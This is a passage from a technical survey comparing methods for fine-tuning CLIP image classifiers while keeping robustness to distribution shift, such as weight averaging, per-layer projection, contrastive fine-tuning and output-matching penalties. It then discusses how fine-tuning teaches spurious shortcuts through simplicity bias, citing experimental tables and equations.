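A uniform penalty makes the most sense when nearly everything in the pre-trained network is worth keeping. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP beat ordinary weight decay on Caltech, a dataset of everyday objects, but did worse on datasets chosen because they differ from ImageNet. On those datasets, combining the two usually worked best, with ordinary weight decay on the upper layers so that they could specialise.

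With CLIP, the benefit of L2-SP ranges from moderate to none. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, found that it raised average accuracy on the five shifted ImageNet sets from 54.8% to 57.9%. In the scores of Nam and colleagues, the gain is about a quarter of a point over four sets. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, measured a loss of 0.2 points over three.

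### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues let the weights move freely during fine-tuning and then bring them part of the way back. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), takes an average of the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁, one weight at a time:

$$f\big(x,\ (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The averaged model is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. It is a single network of the same size as the originals, so averaging adds no computation to training or to classifying an image. The table compares an even mix (α = 0.5) with whichever of the two original models is more accurate on each test set. The figures are accuracies in per cent for ViT-L/14@336px.

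| Test set | Better original model | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 86.2 (fine-tuned) | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 76.8 (fine-tuned) | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 (zero-shot) | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 (zero-shot) | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 (zero-shot) | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 (zero-shot) | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 (zero-shot) | 76.9 |

The averaged model outperforms both of the models it combines on every test set. It scores 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model under distribution shift and 0.6 points higher on ImageNet.

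It is not obvious that averaging should work at all. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer W, averaging the weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging the two models' outputs:

$$g(x)^{\top}\big((1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\big) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^{\top}W_0+\alpha\,g(x)^{\top}W_1$$

No such identity holds for a whole network, because its layers are non-linear. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a model no better than an untrained one. The fine-tuned CLIP model, however, started from the zero-shot one, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. At every α they tested, the mixed model's accuracy was at least the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies. It is less clear why the mix often beats both models, but one possible reason is that the two make different errors.

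Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Choosing settings by ImageNet accuracy is unreliable and could even reduce accuracy under shift. Models trained at two learning rates differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under shift. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8. After averaging, even the model trained at the high rate could achieve combinations of ImageNet and shifted accuracy as good as any that other settings produced. A penalty on distance from the zero-shot weights did not perform as well. The only other method that did was keeping a running average of the weights throughout training.

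The even mix also raised shifted scores on datasets where zero-shot CLIP is weak, by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam. On these and four other shifts, the reference score fell by at most 0.3 points. Goyal and colleagues, using the smaller ViT-B/16, got identical scores on iWildCam with and without averaging an ordinary fine-tuned model. They chose α by accuracy on validation images from the reference distribution, and the identical scores suggest that this procedure selected the fine-tuned model itself. A fixed α of 0.5 avoids this problem, although it may lower reference accuracy somewhat.

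Evidence conflicts on whether averaging helps other network types. Tian and colleagues left WiSE-FT out of their tests of CLIP's ResNet-50 because averaging drastically reduced its accuracy. Mao and colleagues report that averaging, with the best α, raised a CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy on shifted data from 37.6% to 42.2%. Tian's model was trained for 50 epochs without a caption classifier to start from, compared with 10 epochs for Mao's, so its weights may have moved too far from their starting point for averaging to work well.

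### Different limits for different layers

WiSE-FT applies one α to the whole network, although some layers may need to change more than others. Tian and colleagues developed TPGM, the trainable projected gradient method, to set a separate limit for each layer. If a layer's weights θ have moved farther than a radius γ from their starting values θ₀, the method moves them back to that distance:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_0 + \frac{\theta-\theta_0}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert/\gamma\right)}$$

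If a layer has moved a distance of 3 and its limit is 1, it keeps a third of its change, in the same direction. A layer within its limit keeps its full change.

The limits are hard to choose because a ViT-B model has 154 groups of weights, and even two possible radii for each would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. TPGM learns the radii by gradient descent. It updates the weights on the training images, then freezes them and adjusts only the radii to reduce the loss on separate validation images. The radii start close to zero, so a group of weights can move further from its starting values only if this reduces the validation loss.

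Tian and colleagues motivate the separate images with a linear model. Let ε be the distance between the pretrained weights and the true ones, and a the fraction of the fine-tuning change that the projection keeps. Let τ and τ⊥ be the average size of a test input inside and outside the directions covered by the training data. If the fine-tuned weights fit the training data, the expected error satisfies

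$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\tilde{\theta}^{\top}x-y\rvert \le (1-a)\,\epsilon\,\tau + \big(\epsilon + a\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\big)\,\tau_\perp$$

Keeping more of the change lowers the first term and raises the second. When the pretrained weights are nearly right (ε is small), keeping little of the change gives the lowest bound. But the bound is pessimistic. In a single-layer model, gradient descent from the pretrained weights moves them only in directions that the training data cover, so the harm described by the second term would not grow. Kumar and colleagues' feature distortion, by contrast, arises because two layers change together.

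For CLIP's Vision Transformers, TPGM needs only one round of projection, at the end of training. It then amounts to WiSE-FT with a separate α for each group of weights. The next table gives the results for ViT-B, in per cent. The scores under distribution shift look low because the paper evaluates the model over all 1,000 classes on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, while other papers use only the 200 classes that occur in each dataset.

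| Method | ImageNet | Average of ImageNet-A, -R and -Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.7 | 44.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.2 | 40.6 |
| L2-SP | 84.1 | 40.4 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.1 | 50.7 |
| TPGM | 84.2 | 48.6 |
| TPGM with tighter limits | 82.4 | 51.4 |

TPGM gains eight points under shift without losing accuracy on ImageNet, whereas WiSE-FT gains ten but loses two on ImageNet. When TPGM's limits are tightened until its ImageNet accuracy is similar to WiSE-FT's, it beats WiSE-FT by 0.7 points under shift. Separate limits therefore help, but most of the improvement comes from simply moving the weights back towards their original values.

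TPGM learned smaller radii for layers near the input than for those near the output, which fits the common view that early layers detect general patterns such as edges, while later ones are specific to the task. It also learned smaller radii when data were scarce. CLIP's ResNet-50 was trained on a tenth of the photographs in DomainNet, a dataset of 345 classes in several styles. Plain fine-tuning reached 57.4% accuracy on photographs and 19.1% on other styles, while TPGM reached 73.2% and 30.4%. Training only the network's normalisation layers, a much cruder restriction, did nearly as well, with 71.0% and 30.0%.

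Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, replace the learned limits with a simple rule that needs only a few lines of code. Selective projection decay (SPD) pulls a layer back only when two directions disagree. At step t, let g be the gradient of the loss for one layer, so that −g is the direction in which the loss falls fastest. SPD computes

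$$c_t = -g^{\top}(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_0)$$

If c_t is positive, moving farther from the starting point still reduces the loss, and SPD leaves the layer alone. If c_t is negative, the direction of steepest descent points back towards the start. Optimisers such as Adam have momentum, which may keep carrying the layer outwards anyway. SPD counteracts this by correcting the optimiser's proposed weights θ̃:

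$$\theta_t = \tilde{\theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\max(0,\ d_t-d_{t-1})}{d_t}\,(\tilde{\theta}-\theta_0)$$

Here d_t is the distance of the proposed weights from the starting weights, and d_{t−1} is the distance before the step. With λ = 1, the correction cancels any increase in distance. A larger λ moves the layer closer to the starting weights than it was before the step. The sign test has a justification beyond intuition. The sign of c_t matches that of the derivative of the loss with respect to the strength of an L2-SP penalty, so SPD applies a penalty where a stronger one would have reduced the loss.

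In the most informative experiment, Tian and colleagues compared SPD with L2-SP over a range of regularization strengths. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B on DomainNet's clip art and tested it on photographs, sketches, paintings and Quickdraw drawings.

| Penalty | Strength λ | Distance from start | Clip art (%) | Other styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP | 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
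| L2-SP | 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP | 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| SPD | 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD | 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

L2-SP keeps the model closer to its starting point without making it more robust, and at high strengths it ruins the model. The collapse at λ = 0.1 probably happened because the classifying layer started at random and the penalty kept it from learning. Staying close to a good classifier cannot be the cause, because Nam and colleagues measured 65.6% on clip art for zero-shot CLIP. But the random start does not explain why SPD does four points better than L2-SP on other styles when both are at a distance of 0.34 from the original model, so which weights move matters more here than how far they move.

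Compared with plain fine-tuning, SPD raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.7% to 84.2% and average accuracy on four shifted sets from 46.0% to 50.1%. (The paper lists the shifted average for plain fine-tuning as 46.98%, but the four scores average 45.95%.) WiSE-FT reached 55.8% under shift but lost three points on ImageNet. Averaging the weights of an SPD model with the zero-shot weights did slightly better than WiSE-FT on both, with 81.7% on ImageNet and 56.5% under shift, so the two methods are complementary.

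Distance appears to matter more in a comparison from *The Geometry of Robustness*. Plain fine-tuning moved the weights of ViT-B/32 by 0.38 times their original size, compared with 0.11 for TPGM and 0.08 for WiSE-FT. Across these and several other methods, models that moved farther tended to have lower zero-shot accuracy afterwards (a correlation of −0.82). But some of those methods train on images altered to fool the model, which changes much more than the distance, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of distance alone.

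### Keeping the pretraining objective

Limits on the weights leave one large change in place: CLIP learned by matching images to captions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to choose among fixed classes. Goyal and colleagues keep the original task. Their method, FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), turns each label y_i into a caption T_i, such as "a photo of a husky", and continues to minimise the contrastive loss from pretraining:

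$$T_i \sim P_{\text{text}}(\cdot \mid y_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}\big(\{(I_i,T_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)$$

P_text picks one of several caption templates at random, B is the batch size, and η is the learning rate. The model compares each image I_i with the captions in the same batch rather than with a separate row of weights for each class. Training updates both encoders, and classification afterwards works as in zero-shot CLIP, with captions for the class names. Image and text features therefore have to keep matching, whereas the head in ordinary fine-tuning can stop matching the captions that produced it.

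The table gives Goyal and colleagues' ImageNet results for ViT-B/16, in per cent, with and without WiSE-FT's averaging. They chose α by reference accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | ImageNet, averaged | Five shifted sets, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 82.2 | 58.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
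| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

Without averaging, FLYP beats plain fine-tuning by 5.4 points under shift, but LP-FT, which trains the head first, does equally well. FLYP's advantage over LP-FT under shift appears only after averaging. Averaging alone raises plain fine-tuning from 54.8% to 61.3%, a larger gain than FLYP gives without it. On iWildCam, FLYP beat LP-FT by 2.5 points on the reference test and by about one point under shift, a margin similar to the uncertainty.

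It is unclear why the contrastive loss helps. Goyal and colleagues removed the differences between FLYP and ordinary fine-tuning one at a time. Training both encoders with cross-entropy, using the caption embeddings as the head, lowered the iWildCam score by 2 points on the reference test and 0.6 under shift. Keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder lowered it by 2.5 and 1.3 points. Using one caption template instead of 80 had no effect. They concluded that no single difference accounts for the gain and that the match with pretraining itself seems to matter.

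FLYP seems to have a flaw. If a batch contains two huskies, the loss treats the second husky's caption as wrong for the first image. In a dataset with two equally common classes, about half of the captions that count as wrong are right. Surprisingly, removing these false negatives lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on PatchCamelyon, a two-class dataset of tissue images, when it should have helped.

*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models*, from September 2026, reaches a different conclusion on ImageNet. Its method counts every caption from an image's class as correct. Splitting the training signal equally among many correct captions weakens it for each one, so the loss has an extra term that rewards the model for making the correct captions, as a group, more similar to the image than the wrong ones. The method also trains on altered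 copies of the images and names the alteration in the caption.

The paper reports 83.3% on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, compared with 82.6% for FLYP, and accuracy under shift 0.9 points higher than the best earlier method in its comparison. Experiments with the smaller ViT-B/32 show where the gain comes from. Accuracy was 73.7% on ImageNet and 46.4% under shift when only each image's own caption counted as correct. It rose to 78.4% and 51.0% when all captions of the same class counted, and to 79.4% and 51.4% with the remaining refinements. Naming the alteration correctly raised accuracy under shift by 0.7 points over leaving it out, while naming the wrong one lowered it by 3.5.

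These results need not contradict those of Goyal and colleagues. The new method beats FLYP on five of six datasets. The exception is PatchCamelyon, where it scores 89.4% and FLYP scores 90.3%. PatchCamelyon has only two classes, and treating captions of the same class as wrong may do little harm there, or even help. On ImageNet, the altered copies give every image at least one other correct caption in the batch, which makes the problem worse than in FLYP. The success of a modified loss still weakens the idea that fine-tuning has to copy pretraining exactly.

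### Matching the zero-shot model's outputs

The size of a change to a model's weights does not reliably indicate how much its behaviour will change. Several methods therefore run the zero-shot model alongside the one being fine-tuned and directly penalise differences between their outputs.

Mao and colleagues chose to preserve the recognition of context, by which they mean things like background, style and viewpoint. Their method, CAR-FT (context-aware robust fine-tuning), starts from captions such as "a sketch of a husky" and "a photo of a husky". For each context, it averages the text embeddings over all classes, which leaves a vector for "sketch" or "photo" in general. These vectors form a matrix W_ctx, and the model's probabilities for the contexts of an image x are

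$$p_\theta(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{ctx}}^{\top}\,h_\theta(x)\big)$$

where h_θ(x) is the image embedding. The training loss adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\big\Vert\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. If the zero-shot model classifies an image as a blurry photo, the fine-tuned model must too.

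The motivation comes from a test on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Zero-shot CLIP identified the style of 82.5% of the images. After ordinary fine-tuning this fell to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while a model trained with CAR-FT scored 83.5%. Mao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that fine-tuning corrupts the features that represent context. But the test compares image embeddings with text embeddings, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to keep the two aligned, so the information about style might survive in a form that the old text embeddings no longer match. Training a new linear classifier to recognise style from the fine-tuned features would help to distinguish these explanations.

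CAR-FT does improve accuracy, as the results for ViT-B/16 show (in per cent; α for WiSE-FT is the best value).

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuning from the caption classifier | 81.2 | 48.7 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 54.0 |
| CAR-FT | 83.3 | 56.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 58.1 |
| CAR-FT with WiSE-FT | 82.1 | 58.9 |

The benefit almost disappears when the zero-shot model is weak. For two CLIP-like models pretrained on only 15 million images, CAR-FT added 0.2 and 0.3 points of accuracy under shift. Plain fine-tuning had already raised that accuracy by about five points, so a preservation method had little lost accuracy to recover.

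The exact contexts hardly matter. With 80 caption templates, average shifted accuracy was 56.9%. With seven templates drawn at random it was 56.5%, and with seven carefully selected ones it was 56.9% again. Nam and colleagues go further and use text with no meaning at all. Their method, Lipsum-FT (named after "lorem ipsum", printers' dummy text), generates M random strings of tokens t_m from CLIP's vocabulary and keeps each image's similarity to them unchanged:

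$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\big\langle G(t_m),\,F_\theta(x)\big\rangle - \big\langle G(t_m),\,F_{\theta_0}(x)\big\rangle\Big)^2$$

F is the image encoder and G is the text encoder, which stays fixed. Each term in brackets equals ⟨G(t_m), F_θ(x) − F_θ₀(x)⟩, the part of the change in the image's features that lies along the embedding of one random text. Lipsum-FT thus penalises changes in features only along directions that the text embeddings cover. This helps to explain why meaningless text can work, because the strings' embeddings only have to cover the relevant directions.

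Nam and colleagues arrived at this penalty after testing Kumar and colleagues' feature distortion theory on CLIP. The theory predicts that fine-tuning changes the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. When they fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on DomainNet's photographs, they found the opposite, with larger changes for paintings, sketches and other styles. This result counts against the mechanism in the linear model, where unfamiliar inputs keep their old features while the head changes. The broader domain-shift explanation could still hold, because a loss computed on photographs does not ensure that large changes to the features of drawings are good ones.

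Nam and colleagues propose replacing feature distortion with the energy gap, the average squared change in similarity between images and random texts. Among existing methods, those with a smaller gap lost less accuracy under distribution shift. But all these methods keep the model close to its starting point in some way, so the correlation cannot show that preserving the link to text matters more than staying close in general. Nam and colleagues report that Lipsum-FT, which reduces the gap directly, beat earlier methods on DomainNet and ImageNet.

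Among the older methods in their comparison, a running average of the weights did far better than the L2-SP penalty. On DomainNet's four shifted styles, zero-shot CLIP averaged 58.3% and plain fine-tuning 54.7%. L2-SP raised the fine-tuned average only to 55.4%, while the running average reached 58.0% and had the highest reference accuracy of the four models. Wortsman and colleagues likewise found that only averaging matched WiSE-FT.

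CaRot, which Oh and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines a running average with control of the outputs. According to Kim and colleagues, it uses FLYP's contrastive loss and adds a penalty that keeps the similarities between images and captions close to those of a second model, the teacher. The teacher begins as zero-shot CLIP and then follows the model in training as a moving average. In the standard form of such an average, with m slightly below one, the teacher's weights ψ change at each update by

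$$\psi \leftarrow m\,\psi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

Since the teacher is a slower-changing version of the model, this is a form of self-distillation. CAR-FT and Lipsum-FT always compare the model with the original CLIP, while CaRot compares it with a teacher that gradually incorporates what the model learns during fine-tuning. CaRot still depends on a good starting model, and Kim and colleagues report that it fails where CLIP is weak.

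They also tested several of these methods under the same conditions. The shifted scores are averages over ImageNetV2, -R, -A and -Sketch, in per cent. (CaRot's individual scores for ViT-B/16 average 63.4%, although the paper prints 63.7%.)

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, shifted | ViT-L/14, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 84.7 | 65.2 |
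| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 86.2 | 72.8 |
| CAR-FT | 81.9 | 62.5 | 86.3 | 71.9 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.4 | 87.0 | 75.7 |

CaRot leads on both models. CAR-FT beats FLYP under shift on the smaller model but loses to it on the larger one, so neither keeping the pretraining objective nor adding the context penalty is clearly better. On ImageNet-R, zero-shot ViT-B/16 scores 77.7%, while CaRot scores 76.2% and the others score lower. For this model, much of the progress on renditions has come from losing less of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

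### Closeness and resistance to attack

*The Geometry of Robustness* (March 2026) adds resistance to adversarial attacks as a requirement, which the other methods don't address. These attacks are tiny changes to an image designed to make the model misclassify it. In the paper's tests with ViT-B/32, WiSE-FT classified none of the attacked images correctly. Training on attacked images, the standard defence, improved resistance to attacks but reduced accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images.

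The paper's method, GRACE, starts from a bound on the model's error across ordinary, shifted and attacked images. The bound grows with three quantities, and GRACE has a component for each: the squared distance from the pretrained weights, the sharpness of the loss (how fast it rises when the weights change slightly), and the difference between the features of the three kinds of image.

To stay near the original weights, it uses LoRA, a technique that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction:

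$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W has n₁ rows and n₂ columns, B is n₁ × r and A is r × n₂, with r much smaller than n₁ or n₂. A small r restricts the correction to few directions but does not limit its size, so it does not by itself guarantee that the weights stay close to their starting point. In practice, GRACE moved the weights by a relative distance of 0.09, about as little as WiSE-FT.

To reduce sharpness, GRACE adds harmful disturbances to the weights during training and trains the model to perform well despite them. The disturbances are more complex in layers where the loss is steeper. To stabilise the features, GRACE embeds each image three times, once normally, once after an attack on the image and once after a disturbance of the weights. It then penalises the volume the three vectors span, which is zero when they point in the same direction.

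GRACE classified 22.4% of attacked images correctly in the ViT-B/32 tests. The paper also reports that it raised ImageNet accuracy by 10.8%, while average accuracy on shifted data was 57.0%, against 57.4% for zero-shot CLIP. GRACE thus adds some resistance to attack without giving up CLIP's existing robustness. Unlike WiSE-FT in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, it does not improve on zero-shot CLIP under natural shifts.

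### No method chooses which features to keep

All these methods keep the fine-tuned model close to the zero-shot model or to a slowly changing version of it. Some do this selectively. TPGM and SPD let some layers change more than others, based on their effect on the loss, and CAR-FT singles out context, as described by a set of captions. None of these criteria separates core features from spurious ones.

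Suppose CLIP has already learned from web captions to associate snow with huskies, and the fine-tuning photographs show the same pattern. L2-SP and WiSE-FT retain this association along with the rest of what CLIP learned. TPGM uses validation photographs to set how far each layer can change. If those photographs come from the same source, snow predicts the label there too, and TPGM lets a layer that relies on snow change more. CAR-FT preserves the model's ability to recognise a photograph's setting, and nothing in its loss stops the classifier from using that setting to predict the label. A preservation method can slow the learning of a new shortcut, but it will also protect one that CLIP already had, and it may limit changes that would make the model rely more on the dog.

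## The spurious-feature explanation: fine-tuning teaches shortcuts

Any labelled dataset contains patterns unrelated to what its labels mean. For example, ImageNet's photographs of baby pacifiers usually include a baby, so a model can classify many of them correctly without recognising the pacifier. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* that a CLIP ResNet-50 did worse on this class when no baby was in the picture. So zero-shot models already have some shortcuts, as *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) also points out, but fine-tuning can add others. Image classifiers often learn a link between gender and hair colour from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, but Yang and colleagues found that CLIP had not learned it.

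Fine-tuning can teach such shortcuts because training reinforces any cue that lowers the average error, and networks tend to learn the easiest cues first.

### What average error rewards

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Risk Minimization*, describe how images and labels arise:

$$X \leftarrow h_X(X_c, X_n, \varepsilon), \qquad Y \leftarrow h_Y(X_c)$$

X_c stands for the core features, X_n for the non-core features and ε for random noise. All three affect the image X, but only the core features determine the label Y. Non-core features can still correlate with the label because the two kinds of features influence each other or because something else influences both. The functions h_X and h_Y are the same in every domain, but the correlation between snow and huskies can differ across domains.

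Fine-tuning minimises the average loss in a single domain s:

$$R_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_s}\left[-\log \hat{p}_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Nothing in this average separates core from non-core features. It favours whatever predicts the label best in the training data.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose huskies and beagles are equally common. The dog's shape points to the right breed in 90% of photos (in the rest, the dog is blurred or half hidden), and the background points to the right breed in 95% of the training photos. Errors in the two cues are independent. A classifier that uses only shape has an average loss of 0.33. The best possible classifier lowers this to 0.12 by using both cues, weighted by their log-odds of ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2 for shape and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the background. But the background then outweighs shape whenever they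 disagree, so the classifier calls every dog on snow a husky. On photos with random backgrounds, its accuracy is 50%, compared with 90% for the shape classifier, and its average loss is 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from giving each breed a probability of one half.

Here the background helps in training only because shape is sometimes unclear. Such ambiguity can make a non-core feature useful in the long run. For example, snow is a reasonable clue that a half-hidden object is a ski. This is one reason Li, Xie and colleagues balance average against worst-case error in their method. If shape always identified the breed, however, a classifier could reach zero training loss without using the background. Explaining why it might still use the background requires an assumption about how networks learn.

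### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to prefer simple features, and this simplicity bias can make them neglect more complex features entirely. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that separates the classes. The simplest feature needs one piece, a threshold with one class above it and the other below. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

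Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled the values of some features across the test examples, which broke the link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features made no difference, even with 249 of them. Yet the networks learned the banded features perfectly once the researchers removed the simple one. The networks relied on the simple feature even when doing so lowered their accuracy. When it predicted only 95% of labels, they still used nothing else and reached about 95% on test data, although the banded features would have given them 100%.

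Experiments with images gave the same result. Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to small photographs, a zero to each car and a one to each truck. Four standard networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Applying this result to ordinary datasets assumes that spurious features are simpler than core ones, which Shah and colleagues propose as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible for snow and muzzles but may not hold for every shortcut.

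LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that an easy feature can suppress a harder one. Each input in their data is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, which no linear rule can detect. The third number matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. A two-layer network learns to use the third number first, and exponentially fast. This slows all further learning, because an example with margin γ (the network's output times the correct label) affects the weights in proportion to

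$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}$$

At a margin of 5, an example has about 1/75 of the effect it had at a margin of 0. Once the shortcut has given most examples a large margin, training does little to teach the network the harder rule. When the network trains on roughly as much data as it would need to learn the harder rule without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions as d grows.

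The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as d grows. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the harder rule as well but keeps the shortcut. The network also starts from random weights, whereas CLIP already has features for recognising dogs.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, relate the preference for easy features to the size of the dataset. They propose that a network behaves as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels, and so picks the rule p that minimises

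$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because of the rule's errors. Suppose a shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a background rule but saves 0.1 bits per photo. The shape rule gives a shorter total description only with more than 100,000 photos, so a smaller dataset favours the background rule. In experiments with coloured handwritten digits, the dataset size at which networks switched features closely matched the predicted size (a correlation of 0.976).

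The same theory implies that robustness may fall again as the dataset grows, because with enough data a network can also learn complex cues that are specific to the training environment. This fits Radford and colleagues' finding that CLIP probes lost effective robustness as their training set grew. Pretraining should shorten the description of core features, so a pretrained network should need fewer examples to prefer them. Marty and colleagues trained their networks from random weights, so their experiments do not show how much pretraining helps.

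### An easy cue beside a hard one

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested a pretrained network for simplicity bias. They extended Shah and colleagues' pairs to all ten classes of CIFAR-10, matching each class with a handwritten digit, such as 2 for birds. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pairs. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, using MoCo-v2.

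The test used photographs from STL10 instead of CIFAR-10, paired with either matching or random digits. A model that used only the photograph would score the same in both cases, while one that used only the digit would score about 10% with random digits. The table gives percentage accuracy for each level of correlation in the training data.

| Training | 95%, matching | 95%, random | 99%, matching | 99%, random | 100%, matching | 100%, random |
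|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.6 | 79.1 | 93.9 | 78.6 | 95.1 | 77.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 98.1 | 60.2 | 99.3 | 36.3 | 97.9 | 27.0 |
| LP-FT | 97.9 | 84.2 | 94.8 | 78.1 | 95.9 | 75.5 |
| Training from random weights | 91.2 | 18.2 | 96.0 | 12.0 | 94.4 | 10.6 |

Pretraining reduces reliance on the digit. A network trained from random weights uses almost nothing else, while a fully fine-tuned one still reaches 60.2% accuracy with random digits when the training correlation is 95%. But full fine-tuning relies on the digit much more than linear probing or LP-FT does. Randomizing the digits lowers the fully fine-tuned network's accuracy by 38 points at a correlation of 95% and by 71 points at 100%.

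The linear probe's losses are smaller, but feature distortion cannot explain them because a probe leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Its accuracy falls by 12.5 points when random digits replace matching ones, and by 18.1 points when the training correlation was 100%. A model can therefore learn a shortcut just by giving more weight to features it already has.

LP-FT does best at 95%, which suggests that changing the features can help if the head is initialized well and the data contain enough exceptions. It does slightly worse than the probe at 99% and 100%. Kumar and colleagues designed LP-FT to limit distortion, but here it also prevents most of the reliance on digits, so its success on other datasets fits both explanations.

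Trivedi and colleagues also tried to make LP-FT less prone to shortcuts by changing how it trains the probe. They either perturbed the features in ways that made the model uncertain or changed its predictions, or averaged several probes. With random digits, these variants beat ordinary LP-FT by at least two points. Perturbing the features in the second stage worked less well, perhaps because the head already gets a low loss from the digits, so training does little to make the network use the photograph. On ordinary images, the best variant raised average accuracy under distribution shift from 86.8% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10, but there was practically no gain on Living-17. On CIFAR-10, it changed the features as much as ordinary LP-FT did, so its advantage did not come from reducing distortion.

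### Large changes that did no harm

In plain CIFAR-10, without digits, Trivedi and colleagues found that models whose features changed more did not always do worse under shift. This suggests that feature distortion is not the full explanation. They measured change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images and equals 1 if the features have not changed. Accuracies are in per cent.

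| Training | CIFAR-10 (reference) | STL10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.4 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 1.000 |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.4 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 0.683 |
| LP-FT | 94.4 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 0.785 |

Full fine-tuning changed the features most and still did best on STL10, almost eight points ahead of the probe. It was also the most accurate on artificially corrupted images and came just behind LP-FT on CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10's tiny pictures differ a lot from ImageNet photographs, so the network probably had to change its features to process them well.

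This is a weaker objection to the distortion theory than it looks. Kumar and colleagues found that the probe did better than full fine-tuning on the same shift, and differences in training settings may explain the reversal. Moreover, Trivedi and colleagues measured CKA on reference images, whereas Kumar and colleagues define distortion as a mismatch between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. A large change in the features of familiar images does not by itself imply such a mismatch.

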